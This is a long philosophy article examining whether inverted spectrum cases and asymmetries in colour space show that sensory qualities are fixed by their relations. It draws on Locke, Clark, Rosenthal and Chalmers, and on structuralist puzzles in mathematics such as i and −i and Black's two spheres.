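# Inverted spectrum arguments and colour-space asymmetries as tests of whether relations fix sensory qualities

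## Colour qualities, colour spaces and the idea of an inverted spectrum

An inverted spectrum argument begins with two people who sort and name things by colour in the same way but have different colour experiences. Ripe tomatoes give one of them the kind of experience that grass gives the other. Philosophers have mostly used this supposition against theories of mind that would rule it out. On one such theory, the character of a colour experience depends entirely on its relations to other experiences, so red is the quality that is similar to orange, very different from green, and so on. If two experiences could swap places without changing any of those relations, the theory would be incomplete.

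In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), John Locke asked readers to suppose that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea (his word for whatever appears before the mind in perception) that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", can tell the flowers apart, and make themselves understood when they ask for one or the other. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, "because one man's mind could not pass into another man's body".

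Alex Byrne's *Inverted Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies three features of the case. The men have differed from birth, so neither remembers violets looking any other way. They belong to the same language community and learned the word "blue" from the same sorts of flowers. On the natural reading, they also behave exactly alike.

Locke used the case for a modest purpose. His chapter asks whether ideas can be true or false, and he wanted to show that neither man's idea would be false, since each lets him distinguish violets from other things. He added that he believed people's ideas to be mostly alike, but declined to give his reasons, and said that the contrary supposition would be of little use even if someone proved it. The thought was not entirely new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* quote Nicolas Malebranche, who had written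 some fifteen years earlier about people who see an object as yellow with one eye and as green or blue with the other. He observed that if they had been born one-eyed, they would have named colours like everyone else.

Locke also mentions only two flowers and two colours. He does not say whether a marigold's leaves look green, red or some other colour to the man who sees the flower as blue. Blue and yellow stand in relations to every other colour, so exchanging those two alone would disrupt many of those relations. To complete the story, one must say how each colour would look, which requires a map of the colours.

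### Qualities of experience and colours of things

Someone who sees a vermilion patch, then a crimson one, then a turquoise one has three different experiences, and the first two resemble each other more than either resembles the third. An experience's mental quality is the property that makes it the kind of colour experience it is, such as an experience of crimson rather than turquoise. Many philosophers write "qualia" instead, but they use that word in incompatible ways. Frank Jackson uses it for features that physical information leaves out, while Fred Dretske uses it for the colours of objects.

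Most writers on inversion have conscious experience in mind. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, argues that mental qualities can play a role in perception without being conscious, because people sometimes discriminate between stimuli that they deny seeing. Others reply that unconscious discrimination involves no mental qualities. The inversion question arises on either view, but on Rosenthal's it also applies to unconscious states.

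A mental quality belongs to someone's seeing of a tomato, whereas the tomato keeps its colour even in a closed refrigerator, whatever colour turns out to be (perhaps a way of reflecting light). Locke was also careful about this distinction, writing that the name "blue" stands only for the mark by which our eyes distinguish a violet, and applies equally well whether the violet really has the colour we seem to see or just a texture that produces the idea in us. Because English uses "red" for both the colour and the mental quality, a "red quality" is best taken as shorthand for the quality that red things produce in an ordinary viewer.

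In *Spectrum Inversion*, Ross further divides the experience itself into a "colour-feeling" aspect, which is what it is like to have the experience, and a "colour-representing" aspect, by which it presents an object as having some colour. One might then say that both of Locke's men correctly see the violet as blue, although it feels different to each. Representationalists, who hold that the feeling cannot vary unless the represented colour does, will say instead that at least one of the men sees the violet's colour incorrectly.

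### The colour solid

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which maintains the standard vocabulary of colour science, lists three attributes of perceived colour: hue, brightness or lightness, and colourfulness or saturation. A lemon differs from a lime in hue, and a pale grey differs from a dark one in lightness. Saturation is vividness. It is high in the red of a fire engine, low in a pastel, and absent in black, white and grey. The CIE defines psychophysical colour separately, as a specification of the stimulus rather than of how it looks.

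A map built from these can begin with hue. Red shades through orange into yellow, yellow into green, green into blue, and blue through purple back into red, which is why the CIE defines hue by reference to a closed ring. The wavelengths of light, however, run in a line from short to long, and the purples that close the ring correspond to no single wavelength. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, a 2024 paper on quality spaces, concludes from this that a space of qualities need not mirror the physical space of its stimuli.

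Adding a vertical axis through the centre of the ring, from black at the bottom through the greys to white at the top, produces a colour solid. A colour's angle around the axis gives its hue, its height gives its lightness, and its distance from the axis gives its saturation. The Munsell system's version of the solid is lopsided because the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. If one treats the points as mental qualities instead of paint samples, the solid becomes a quality space, a model in which each quality is a point or small region and distance stands for dissimilarity.

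Some hues on the hue ring appear distinctive because they look unmixed. Some reds look neither yellowish nor bluish, for example, whereas every orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. Red, yellow, green and blue each have an unmixed shade, called a unique hue. The CIE defines a *unique hue* as one that cannot be further described using any hue name but its own. The remaining hues, such as orange and purple, are called binary. The unique hues form two opponent pairs, red with green and yellow with blue. Nothing looks both reddish and greenish, or both bluish and yellowish.

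Experimenters find a person's unique hues by asking the person to pick them out. In *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, for example, observers moved a pointer around a displayed hue circle to the yellow that was neither red nor green, or to the orange that held equal amounts of red and yellow, and the experimenters averaged eight settings for each. Matthen, in *Unique Hues and Colour Experience*, compares unique hues with lines of longitude. Greenwich marks zero degrees by convention, and Delhi would have done as well. Orange could not replace unique red in that way, because orange looks compound. So a unique hue seems to have something besides its distances from other hues, and a theory on which relations fix everything must account for it, perhaps by counting "looks like a mixture of" among the relations.

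The evidence for treating the unique hues as landmarks in colour space is mixed. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila concludes that none of the reasons philosophers have given for the unique–binary distinction justifies belief in it. Forder, Bosten and colleagues (2017), in *A neural signature of the unique hues*, found that one component of the brain's electrical activity, about 230 milliseconds after a colour appeared, peaked earlier for unique hues than for the hues between them. But they place this response after perceptual processing proper, and they leave open whether wiring, language or the environment produces it. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, had observers match the afterimages they saw after staring at a coloured patch and then at grey. The matches followed a model of adaptation in the eye's cone receptors, although textbooks use afterimages to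 illustrate opponency because they supposedly appear in the opponent colour. This removes a piece of evidence for an opponent mechanism, but it does not show that a reddish green is possible.

### Measuring distance

Distances in a colour space are usually measured in just noticeable differences, or JNDs. On Rosenthal's definition, two stimuli are a JND apart for a person at a given time if that person can tell them apart but would take them for the same if they were physically any closer. People are inconsistent near this limit, so experimenters set the JND statistically. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) showed people three blobs, two of one colour and one of another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. They set the threshold at two thirds correct, where guessing would give one third. Mapping one plane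 of equal-luminance colours took about 6,000 trials for each of eight participants, and checking the result took about as many again. Thresholds were smallest near the grey of the background and grew with distance from it.

Discrimination experiments measure differences between stimuli, so applying their results to qualities requires an argument. Rosenthal argues that nobody could tell two stimuli apart by sight if both produced the same quality, so a map of what a person can discriminate is also a map of that person's qualities. On this account, the dissimilarity of two qualities is the number of just-noticeable differences between the corresponding stimuli.

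Colour maps based on just-noticeable differences (JNDs) differ from those based on judgements of mixture. The Swedish Natural Colour System is based on the unique hues and places red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. The Munsell system spaces hues by JNDs. Matthen notes that there are more JNDs between red and green through blue than through yellow, so Munsell's circle does not place the opponent pairs opposite each other. He also reports David MacAdam's estimate that a flat space with all JNDs equal would need six dimensions. The familiar colour solid is therefore an idealisation, and whether an exchange of qualities "preserves the relations" may depend on which relations the map represents.

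### What changes places, and for whom

The hue circle of the Natural Colour System lets us complete Locke's story. Rotating the circle by half a turn maps reds to greens, blues to yellows, and bluish greens to yellowish reds. The literature calls an ordinary perceiver Nonvert and one whose colour qualities are switched in this way Invert. When both look at a banana, Invert has the quality that Nonvert gets from something blue, and the same mapping applies to everything else they see.

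Only the experiences have changed places. The banana is still yellow, and light at 650 to 700 nanometres is still red. The phrase "inverted spectrum" wrongly suggests that these colours change too. It may also suggest flipping the rainbow end to end, which would leave green where it was and would not specify what happens to the purples. Not every rotation of the hue circle would work. A turn of 45 degrees would take unique red to orange, so if Invert were asked whether the purest red she can find looks at all mixed, she would presumably say yes.

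Locke's inversion is intersubjective, since it holds between two people, whereas an intrasubjective inversion happens to one person over time. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who says that everything red looks blue today and vice versa, and that the glowing coals look cold and the sky warm. This person can notice and report the change by comparing today's experiences with yesterday's, but Locke's men can't make such a comparison because neither has ever had the other's experiences. Some philosophers go further and deny that comparing qualities across people makes sense at all, a position that Sydney Shoemaker named the Frege–Schlick view. On this view, Locke's case is meaningless rather than false, which is one reason why defenders of inversion often start with a single person and then try to extend the argument to differences between people.

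### What stays the same

An inversion is only interesting if something stays constant while the qualities differ, and authors hold different things constant. The least demanding choice is behaviour, including what people would do under tests that nobody has run. An undetectable inversion makes no difference to any discrimination, comparison, report or other behaviour. Notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explain that a difference in dispositions, even one too slight for anyone ever to notice, makes an inversion detectable in principle.

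Functional sameness requires more than matching behaviour. The inner states must also have the same causes and the same effects, both on one another and on behaviour. Suppose a woman sees red things as green but silently translates before she speaks, and no questioning would ever reveal this. She behaves as her neighbours do, but her mind takes a step that theirs do not. Physical sameness is the strictest of the three and requires the body and brain to match. Given the same laws of nature, physical duplicates are functional duplicates and functional duplicates behave alike, but neither converse holds.

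The more an inversion holds constant, the more it would refute, and the harder it is to show that it is possible. Inversion with behaviour held constant would refute behaviourism, the view that the mind is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor used the functional version against functionalism in 1972, and a physical version would count against physicalism. Many who accept the functional version do not accept the physical one. Ross reports that Block allows that examining the brain could reveal an inversion that behaviour does not.

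Structural individuation is the thesis that a quality's relations to other qualities make it the quality it is. An inversion that tests this thesis must hold something else constant, namely the relations among the qualities themselves, including which is closer to which and by how many steps. The test is whether two qualities can change places while every relation stays the same. Austen Clark thinks that explaining these relations through psychophysics and the nervous system also explains the qualities. Shoemaker grants that functional facts can account for the relations but denies that those facts settle which quality occupies which position. Rosenthal makes the dispute about the shape of the quality space. If the space has no axis of symmetry, any inversion distorts the relations in it.

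## How a quality can be fixed by its position among other qualities

Whether a quality space has an axis of symmetry depends on which relations make it up, and structuralists about qualities disagree about which relations to include. Some admit only resemblances between qualities. Others include the stimuli that a person can tell apart, or the brain states that accompany each quality.

### Similarity without stimuli

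The easiest way to explain the word "red" is to point at something red, such as a geranium. Clark (2000) argues in *A Theory of Sentience* that no explanation of this kind can state what makes red the quality it is. Geranium petals might have evolved to be yellow, and fire engines could look red even if geraniums had never existed. Physically different mixtures of light can look exactly alike, and the same mixture can look different once the eye has adapted to red light. When people choose the unique, or pure, green from an array of greenish chips, each person reliably picks the same chip again, but different people pick different chips.

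On this view, people share the pattern of relations among qualities. No two people have identically shaped thigh bones, yet anyone who knows how the bones of a leg connect can find the femur. Clark would likewise define orange as something like the quality midway between red and yellow, complementary to turquoise, and more similar to red or yellow than to turquoise. Since "red", "yellow" and "turquoise" need definitions of the same sort, they must all be defined at once to avoid circularity. To do this, one writes down every similarity relation among the colour qualities in a single sentence and then replaces each colour word with a variable: there are qualities *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* such that *x* lies midway between *y* and *z*, is more similar to either than to *w*, and so on. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. Orange is whatever occupies the *x* position, and the sentence contains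 no colour names or references to stimuli.

Clark's Ramsey sentence uses only relations of similarity, whereas those of functionalists relate mental states by cause and effect. Clark doubts that any cause or effect is unique to orange, because turquoise could have played the same causal role in someone's mental life.

The orange of a patch can depend on relations even though it looks as if it is simply there. Clark points out that a bag of groceries also seems to have its weight all by itself, though its weight depends on the mass and distance of the Earth. He also cites a 1948 experiment in which Hans Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring from a second projector. Brightening the ring made the disc look darker, although the disc's light had not changed. When observers adjusted one disc to match another with a different surround, they made the ratio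 of disc light to ring light roughly the same in both, even when one disc reflected up to ten times as much light as the other.

The experiment shows that the grey someone sees depends on a relation between two lights, but it leaves open whether the grey quality consists in its relations to other qualities. Clark addresses that question more directly, arguing that if orange were intrinsic, its resemblance to red and yellow would be an accident, and the same orange might have resembled blue instead. A defender of intrinsic qualities can reply that the resemblance follows from what each quality is like, just as two sticks match in length because of the length each one has.

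### Counting steps between stimuli

Rosenthal begins with the stimuli that Clark leaves out. One starts with any colour sample, finds the samples that are one just noticeable difference (JND) away from it, and repeats this from each of those. An edge of the space is reached when a change to the stimulus makes it invisible instead of producing a new colour. Mapping a whole space this way would be impractical, so Rosenthal recommends statistical shortcuts. The procedure is meant to define the space, and the resulting map of stimuli also serves as his map of qualities.

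Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, distrusts judgements of similarity between qualities. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is hard to know even how to decide whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Rosenthal also cites experiments in which people were slower and less accurate when matching how colours looked to them than when matching the coloured surfaces. Conscious comparison can also miss differences, as in an experiment by Diana Raffman in which people judged two patches to be the same colour and then adjusted a disc to match them. As the wavelengths of the patches increased over the trials, so did the settings of the disc, although people had judged the patches in each pair identical. A map based on conscious similarity would miss the differences that guided their matching.

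Clark objects to counting steps because one just-noticeable difference (JND) may be bigger than another, so equal counts need not mean equal dissimilarity. Rosenthal accepts that JNDs vary in size but thinks this is a minor problem compared with the faults of any other measure.

The two accounts also differ over how much of the quality space is needed to fix one quality. Clark's Ramsey sentence covers the whole structure, so each quality is fixed by its relations to all the others. Rosenthal calls this holism "unfounded" and individuates qualities locally. On his account, a quality is the property that lets a perceiver distinguish a particular stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours, and distant colours play no part. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, nevertheless read the theory holistically. They match each quality to the perceptible property at the corresponding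 location in the space of stimuli, so what a quality represents depends on the layout of the whole space.

### Are there any qualities to arrange?

All this assumes that perceptual states have mental qualities. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne argues that they have none of the kind Rosenthal describes. If people had easy access to a "red" property of their own states, one would expect them to have a word for it. Rosenthal thinks they do, because he holds that "red" means one thing when applied to tomatoes and another when applied to experiences. Byrne argues that if there were mental qualities, this double-meaning theory would be true, but that it is false, so there are no mental qualities.

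Byrne's evidence is linguistic. "Red experience" is a philosopher's idiom, like "red tape", and its parts don't reveal its meaning. People do call afterimages red, but Byrne takes them to be describing the patch that seems to float on the wall rather than their state of seeing it. They can also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato. If "red" meant one thing for afterimages and another for tomatoes, that comparison should sound as strange as saying that you and a low-carb diet are both healthy.

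One might reply that mental qualities exist but are so hard to notice that nobody has named them. Byrne answers that Rosenthal cannot say this. On Rosenthal's theory, a perception is conscious only if the perceiver has a thought about its mental quality, so conscious seeing would be rare if these qualities were hard to notice.

Clark treats the qualities of sensory states as something we infer to explain how things look. His model is Thomas Young, who in 1801 inferred that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor from the fact that three coloured lights are enough to match any other. A property known in this way doesn't need an everyday name, so Byrne's objection is more damaging to Rosenthal's combination of views than to structural individuation in general. If there were no mental qualities of any kind, an inversion would have to be a difference in the colours that things appear to have,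 which is how representationalists already describe it.

### Finding the same structure in the brain

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, defend what they call neurophenomenal structuralism, the view that relations to other experiences individuate each type of experience and that brain activity mirrors the structure of these relations. A structure here is a set of items with relations defined on it. A homomorphism maps one structure to another so that, whenever some items stand in a relation, the items they map to stand in the corresponding relation. An isomorphism also pairs the items one to one and preserves the relations in both directions.

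Fink and colleagues expect a many-to-one homomorphism from the relevant brain states onto experiences, rather than an isomorphism. People lose neurons without any change in the colours they experience, so several brain states presumably go with the same experience. This lets researchers reject a brain area as the basis of colour experience if its activity varies with colour but arranges the colours in the wrong pattern.

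Fink and colleagues apply this to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger showed people eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring. In the visual area V4, the patterns of activity formed a closed loop in the order of the hues. Activity in V1, an earlier stage of visual processing, did not form such a loop, although it was a better guide to which colour was on the screen. They conclude that V4 is the better candidate for the neural basis of colour experience.

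The ring also shows that a very regular pattern can leave the position of each colour undetermined. Eight evenly spaced points on a circle have sixteen rotations and reflections that preserve every distance, including the rotation that moves nothing. Nobody could tell from such an ideal ring alone which cluster belonged to red. The researchers know because they chose the stimuli. Fink and colleagues expect the full colour space to be complex and asymmetrical enough that unrelated brain areas will rarely match it by chance. The same asymmetry would be needed to identify the red cluster from the pattern alone.

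Fink and colleagues also accept the holism that Rosenthal rejects. They infer that people with red–green colour blindness, whose colour space is structured differently, differ from other people in all their colour experiences, including those of blue. On a local account, a blue might stay the same as long as its immediate neighbours did. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, a 2024 paper that builds on the same two claims, argues that researchers cannot obtain the structure of experience without some first-person access, however indirect. Rosenthal used stimuli to try to avoid the need for such access.

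### Coordinates and the names of axes

A list of numbers can also give a quality's position. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, does this for a simplified visual field. Two numbers locate a point in the field, and three more give the colour there: one for red versus green, one for blue versus yellow and one for brightness, each between −1 and 1. A person's entire visual experience at a moment is then a function that assigns three colour numbers to every point.

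The numbers are uninformative until someone says what the axes stand for, and Chalmers considers three ways to specify them. A strong specification identifies the axes as phenomenal redness, phenomenal blueness and brightness. This plausibly captures the whole experience, but it uses the notion of phenomenal redness, which a structuralist was supposed to replace with relations. A weak specification identifies each axis only as a dimension of experience. That leaves open whether the experience is visual, since sounds spread across a two-dimensional field might have the same structure. If any assignment of numbers counts as a dimension, almost any collection of experiences will fit, which is a version of an objection named after the mathematician Max Newman. An intermediate specification identifies three axes as colour dimensions and two as spatial dimensions, but not which colour axis is which.

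Suppose the colour axes are red, blue and brightness, in that order. Unique red at full brightness has the coordinates (1, 0, 1), and unique blue has (0, 1, 1). If we list the blue axis first instead, unique blue becomes (1, 0, 1). Someone who knows only that an experience has the coordinates (1, 0, 1) therefore cannot tell whether it is of red or blue.

So far this only changes the notation, like writing longitude before latitude. It becomes an inversion if we keep the axes in their original order and move each quality to the position with its first two coordinates swapped.

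| Quality | Original position (red, blue, brightness) | New position | Quality originally there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique red | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | Unique blue |
| Unique blue | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | Unique red |
| Unique green | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | Unique yellow |
| Orange | (½, −½, 1) | (−½, ½, 1) | Turquoise |
| Purple | (½, ½, 1) | (½, ½, 1) | Purple |

Exchanging the red and blue coordinates leaves the distance between any two qualities unchanged, because straight-line distance does not depend on the order of the coordinates. The exchange works because Chalmers's colour space is a cube that is symmetric with respect to red and blue. In the human colour solid it would work only if, among other things, the most vivid blues were exactly as light as the most vivid reds.

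A structuralist can therefore look for further relations that tell the axes apart. Chalmers doubts that this would be enough, for a reason unrelated to symmetry. He appeals to Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and could learn every structural fact about seeing a rose without knowing what it is like. Clark replies that she lacks a sample rather than a fact. He compares her to someone who has received endless radio messages from a distant planet, including its words for left and right, but cannot tell which word is which until a native holds up a hand. This comparison is awkward for Clark because the messages fail to settle left and right for a reason that doesn't apply to an asymmetrical colour space: a mirror-image planet could have sent the same messages, but such a space has no mirror image of that kind.

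### The inversion test

The coordinate example is one case of a general argument:

1. A quality is the quality it is because of its relations to the other qualities in its space.
2. Some one-to-one mapping of the space onto itself preserves all those relations and yet exchanges two qualities, such as red and blue.
3. Given such a mapping, the relations are the same before and after the exchange, so they cannot record that anything has happened.
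4. So either the exchange is no real change, or relations do not fix qualities and premise 1 is false.

Mathematicians call a mapping like the one in premise 2 an automorphism. To test Clark's account, the mapping must preserve similarities; to test Rosenthal's, it must preserve the number of just-noticeable differences (JNDs) between qualities.

A defender of premise 1 can say that the exchange changes nothing, and that "before" and "after" describe one situation. Chalmers thinks that Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct the world from similarities between experiences, would have dismissed inversion hypotheses as meaningless in this way. But red and blue look different side by side, so a theory that gives them the same relational description has to explain what makes them two qualities. Rosenthal accepts that such a theory could not explain this. He argues that a space with an axis of symmetry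 would represent the qualities on either side as identical, and would in effect fold over on itself. In his 2023 paper, he adds that a creature with such a space could not distinguish stimuli on one side from those on the other. That does not follow from counting JNDs, because two points on opposite sides of the axis can be many JNDs apart.

Asymmetries in human colour space count against premise 2. If reds and blues differ in how many shades they contain, how vivid they can become or how light they are at their most vivid, then swapping them changes some relation between colours. Clark thinks the space is overwhelmingly likely to be asymmetrical because it is a product of biology. But refuting premise 2 for human colour would not prove premise 1, and it would leave the argument intact for any creature with a symmetrical space. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that a believer in intrinsic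 qualities can accept that each quality has a unique location but deny that the location makes it the quality it is. Similarly, a fingerprint can identify a person without making her who she is.

### What a tie to stimuli changes

Clark distinguishes two kinds of inversion. In the first, tomatoes start to produce the quality that grass used to produce, and vice versa, while the qualities keep their relations to one another. He sees no threat in this, because stimuli play no part in his definitions, so orange is still orange when different stimuli produce it. The second kind would be a threat, because orange would stay orange while coming to resemble blue more than yellow, but he finds that inconceivable.

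However, his confidence about the tomatoes depends on the colour space being asymmetrical. To say that they now produce the green quality, he needs a relational description that fits green but not red. If the space were perfectly symmetrical, the Ramsey sentence would contain no such description, so he could not say what had changed.

The same case has a different result on a stimulus-tied account. Rosenthal describes the mental quality of red as the property that enables us to pick out physically red objects. Taken strictly, this means that whatever quality enables Invert to tell ripe tomatoes from slightly more orange ones is the red quality. Each position in the space is then tied to particular stimuli. A mapping that exchanges red and green cannot preserve those ties, because red goes with tomatoes and green with grass. Premise 2 is therefore false even for a perfectly circular set of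 hues.

People who find inversion conceivable will object that this assumes what they deny, since they were imagining that tomatoes might produce different qualities in different people. Rosenthal replies that inversion seems conceivable because of two assumptions: that consciousness is built into mental qualities, and that we know about them only by having them. If so, what we learn about a quality through consciousness overrides any other evidence. But we can't learn about the quality's causal ties to stimuli or behaviour that way, so the quality that tomatoes produce could seemingly vary undetectably between people. Rosenthal rejects both assumptions. He thinks that mental qualities can occur unconsciously, and we often know from people's behaviour that they are in pain. He concludes that if we can learn about qualities from what people discriminate, we could detect any inversion.

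The diagnosis plausibly fits anyone who thinks qualities are wholly private, but a defender of inversion need not think that. She can agree that discrimination tests reveal which qualities are close together and how many steps separate them. In a symmetrical space, Nonvert and Invert would give the same results on every such test. Rosenthal therefore still needs either an asymmetrical space or the strict tie between qualities and stimuli to reach his conclusion.

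The strict tie also has a drawback when we compare people. Rosenthal constructs each space for one person at one time and expects people's qualities to vary slightly. Suppose a chip looks pure green to Otto and slightly bluish to Sally, and both can tell it from its nearest neighbours. Otto and Sally have the same quality if the chip fixes it, but different qualities if the relations to blue and yellow fix it.

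## When two positions in a structure cannot be told apart

The inversion test threatens structural individuation only if some mapping of a quality space onto itself moves a quality and still preserves every relation. Such mappings are common in mathematics, where they have caused a similar problem. A theory that treats numbers as only positions in a pattern seems unable to distinguish two numbers whose relations match.

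### The symmetries of a square

An automorphism of a structure is a one-to-one mapping of the set of its positions onto itself, such that positions stand in a relation exactly when the positions they map to stand in that relation. The identity mapping, which maps each position to itself, is always an automorphism.

Four points, A, B, C and D, lie in order around the corners of a square, and distance is the only relation between them. Each corner is one side-length from its two neighbours and one diagonal from the opposite corner. Most of the 24 ways to rearrange the points change some distance. For example, swapping only A and B puts A one side-length from C instead of one diagonal. A rearrangement that preserves every distance, called an automorphism, can send A to any of the four corners. B must then go next to A's new position, which leaves two choices, and C and D have only one place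 each. So there are eight automorphisms: four rotations (counting the identity as a turn of zero degrees) and four reflections.

Doing one of the eight automorphisms after another gives one of the eight, and each has an inverse among them that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a collection a group, and write Aut(*M*) for the automorphism group of a structure *M*. The orbit of a position is the set of positions the automorphisms can take it to. All four corners of the square are in one orbit, because repeated quarter turns take A to each of the others.

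If we paint corner A, the paint adds a relation, so an automorphism must send A to itself. Only two mappings do so: the identity and the reflection across the diagonal through A and C, which exchanges B and D. C can now be identified as the corner opposite the painted one. B and D are both next to the painted corner, and nothing in the structure distinguishes them. If we also paint B a second colour, only the identity is left, so the structure is rigid.

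| Marked corners | Automorphisms | Orbits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | A, B, C and D together |
| A | 2 | A alone; C alone; B with D |
| A and C, with different marks | 2 | A alone; C alone; B with D |
| A and B, with the same mark | 2 | A with B; C with D |
| A and B, with different marks | 1 | Each corner alone |

The same items can be rigid under one set of relations and symmetrical under another. Ketland (2006), in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles*, points out that the natural numbers in their usual order are rigid. Zero is the only number with nothing before it, one comes next, and so on. The integers in their usual order are not rigid, because adding five to every integer preserves the order. If the relation is addition instead, adding five no longer preserves it, but reversing every sign does. If we include multiplication too, reversing every sign does not preserve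 the structure, because 1 × 1 is 1 but −1 × −1 is not −1.

In a finite structure, two positions in different orbits always have different relational descriptions. This can fail in an infinite structure. In *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (2011), Caulton and Butterfield construct one in which no symmetry carries one object to another, yet every condition expressible in first-order logic is true of both or of neither. Each object is related to infinitely many things, and the two differ only in the size of that infinity, a difference first-order logic cannot express. This cannot happen in a quality space with finitely many discriminable points.

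### The numbers i and −i

Mathematicians can construct the natural numbers out of sets in several ways. For example, 2 is a member of 4 if each number is the set of all smaller numbers, but not if each number is the set whose only member is the number before it. Arithmetic works equally well either way, and in 1965 Paul Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets. Some philosophers, notably Stewart Shapiro, now hold that a number is a position in an abstract structure, with nothing more to it than its relations to the other positions. Structural individuation makes much the same claim about qualities.

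The complex numbers are a problem for this view. They extend the real numbers with a number *i* whose square is −1, but −*i* also has the square −1. Conjugation, which turns each *a* + *bi* into *a* − *bi*, preserves all sums and products. For example, (1 + *i*)(2 + *i*) is 1 + 3*i*, and (1 − *i*)(2 − *i*) is 1 − 3*i*. Conjugation exchanges *i* and −*i*, so they share an orbit, and neither has a relational description that the other lacks.

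The view that a position is nothing beyond its relations seems to imply that positions in the same orbit are identical, which is false for *i* and −*i* in the complex numbers. If *i* = −*i*, then 2*i* = 0 and so *i* = 0, but the square of *i* is −1, not 0. Wigglesworth (2018) credits this objection chiefly to John Burgess, Geoffrey Hellman and Jukka Keränen. The objection applies to every structure that isn't rigid. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) notes that, on the principle of identity Keränen thinks structuralists must accept, "1" and "−1" would name the same position in the integers under addition. Every point of the Euclidean plane would be the same point, because a shift can take any point to any other.

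### A railway map and two spheres

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), Rudolf Carnap tried to pick out objects by structure alone. He imagined a railway map with no names or true distances, only dots for stations and lines for the connections between them. Someone who knows the real network can often work out which dot is which by counting the lines that meet at a station, then the stops before the next junction, and so on. If two stations still look the same, one can add other relations between places, such as telephone connections. Carnap accepted that science could not distinguish two places that remained alike in every relation known to it. He allowed that they might differ subjectively, since a person can be in one and not the other, but a person in the other place could say the same thing.

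In 1952, Max Black described a case where this procedure fails. Two exactly similar spheres are some distance apart in otherwise empty space. Whatever is true of one, including its distance from a sphere like itself, is true of the other. One speaker in Black's dialogue proposes calling them Castor and Pollux. The other replies that no one can use these names because nothing in that universe fixes which sphere is Castor.

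### Two positions with no first and second

Black's spheres are a counterexample to the claim that two things always differ in some property, but a relation still shows that there are two of them, because each sphere is some distance from the other and no distance from itself. In the 2000s, Simon Saunders and James Ladyman used relations of this sort to answer the problem of symmetrical structures. Two things are weakly discernible if they stand in some relation that nothing has to itself. The numbers *i* and −*i* are weakly discernible because they add up to 0, while neither gives 0 when added to itself. The relation must exclude zero, which is its own negative. A structuralist can then say that relations distinguish the two numbers.

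Weak discernibility shows that *i* and −*i* are two numbers, but not which is which. As Ketland explains, automorphisms preserve every relation definable in a structure. So if a relation defined by sums and products put *i* ahead of −*i*, it would also put −*i* ahead of *i*, because conjugation is an automorphism that swaps them. Similarly, B and D in the marked square are a diagonal apart, but no description puts one of them first.

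Ketland thinks that weak discernibility achieves little in the case of *i* and −*i*. Saying that two numbers sum to zero already requires the notion of equality, he argues, and with that notion one can say directly that *i* does not equal −*i*. The reply also fails for some structures. In *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, Leitgeb and Ladyman (2007) consider graphs, which consist of nodes and lines joining them. Graph theorists count two unlabelled graphs with two nodes, one with a line between the nodes and one without. In the first, each node has a line to the other but not to itself, so the nodes are weakly discernible. In the second, no relation holds between the nodes except that they are distinct. Such graphs are not rare, as 11 of the 156 unlabelled graphs with six nodes have at least two isolated nodes.

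Leitgeb and Ladyman conclude that distinctness is itself one of the relations that make up a structure. The two-node graph has two nodes because that is what the graph is, and no further fact explains why. On their view, exchanging the nodes produces exactly the same graph, because neither node has a private essence that would make the exchange a real change. Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, likewise denies that mathematical objects need anything to individuate them. He suggests that "*i*" works like a letter introduced during a proof. One says "let *i* be a square root of −1" and carries on without having picked one root over the other.

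Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, objects to treating distinctness as basic because, if two things could share all their properties and relations, including location, nobody could know whether what seemed to be one thing was really two or three. Leitgeb and Ladyman reply that we know the two-node graph as a whole. We can construct it by adding a node to a one-node graph, without first having to encounter the nodes and count them.

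### Two hues without a fact about which is which

To apply this to qualities, suppose that red, yellow, green and blue occupy corners A, B, C and D of the square, and that distances are the only relations among them. Reflection across the yellow–blue diagonal swaps red and green and leaves yellow and blue in place, so every description of red in terms of distance also fits green. Human hues stand in other relations too, which may block some of these symmetries.

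Red and green are still weakly discernible, because red is a diagonal away from green but at zero distance from itself. Any two points in a space with a distance are weakly discernible in the same way, since each point is at zero distance from itself and at a greater distance from every other point. A quality space made of distances therefore never contains anything like two isolated nodes, so structuralists about qualities need not treat distinctness as basic. Rosenthal's claim that a symmetrical space would fold over on itself would follow from Keränen's principle that positions in the same orbit are identical, but that principle fails for the four hues.

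But weak discernibility does not fully answer someone who believes in intrinsic qualities. Suppose a creature with the four-hue space sees only red on Monday and only green on Tuesday. The two days have the same relational description, but the creature's experiences differ. A structuralist can say that the difference consists in the relation between the two experiences, which are far apart in the space. The opponent will say that they are far apart because of what each is like, and that Monday's experience was already like something before there was any green to compare it with. This is the earlier dispute over whether resemblance explains quality or quality explains resemblance, and counting positions does not resolve it.

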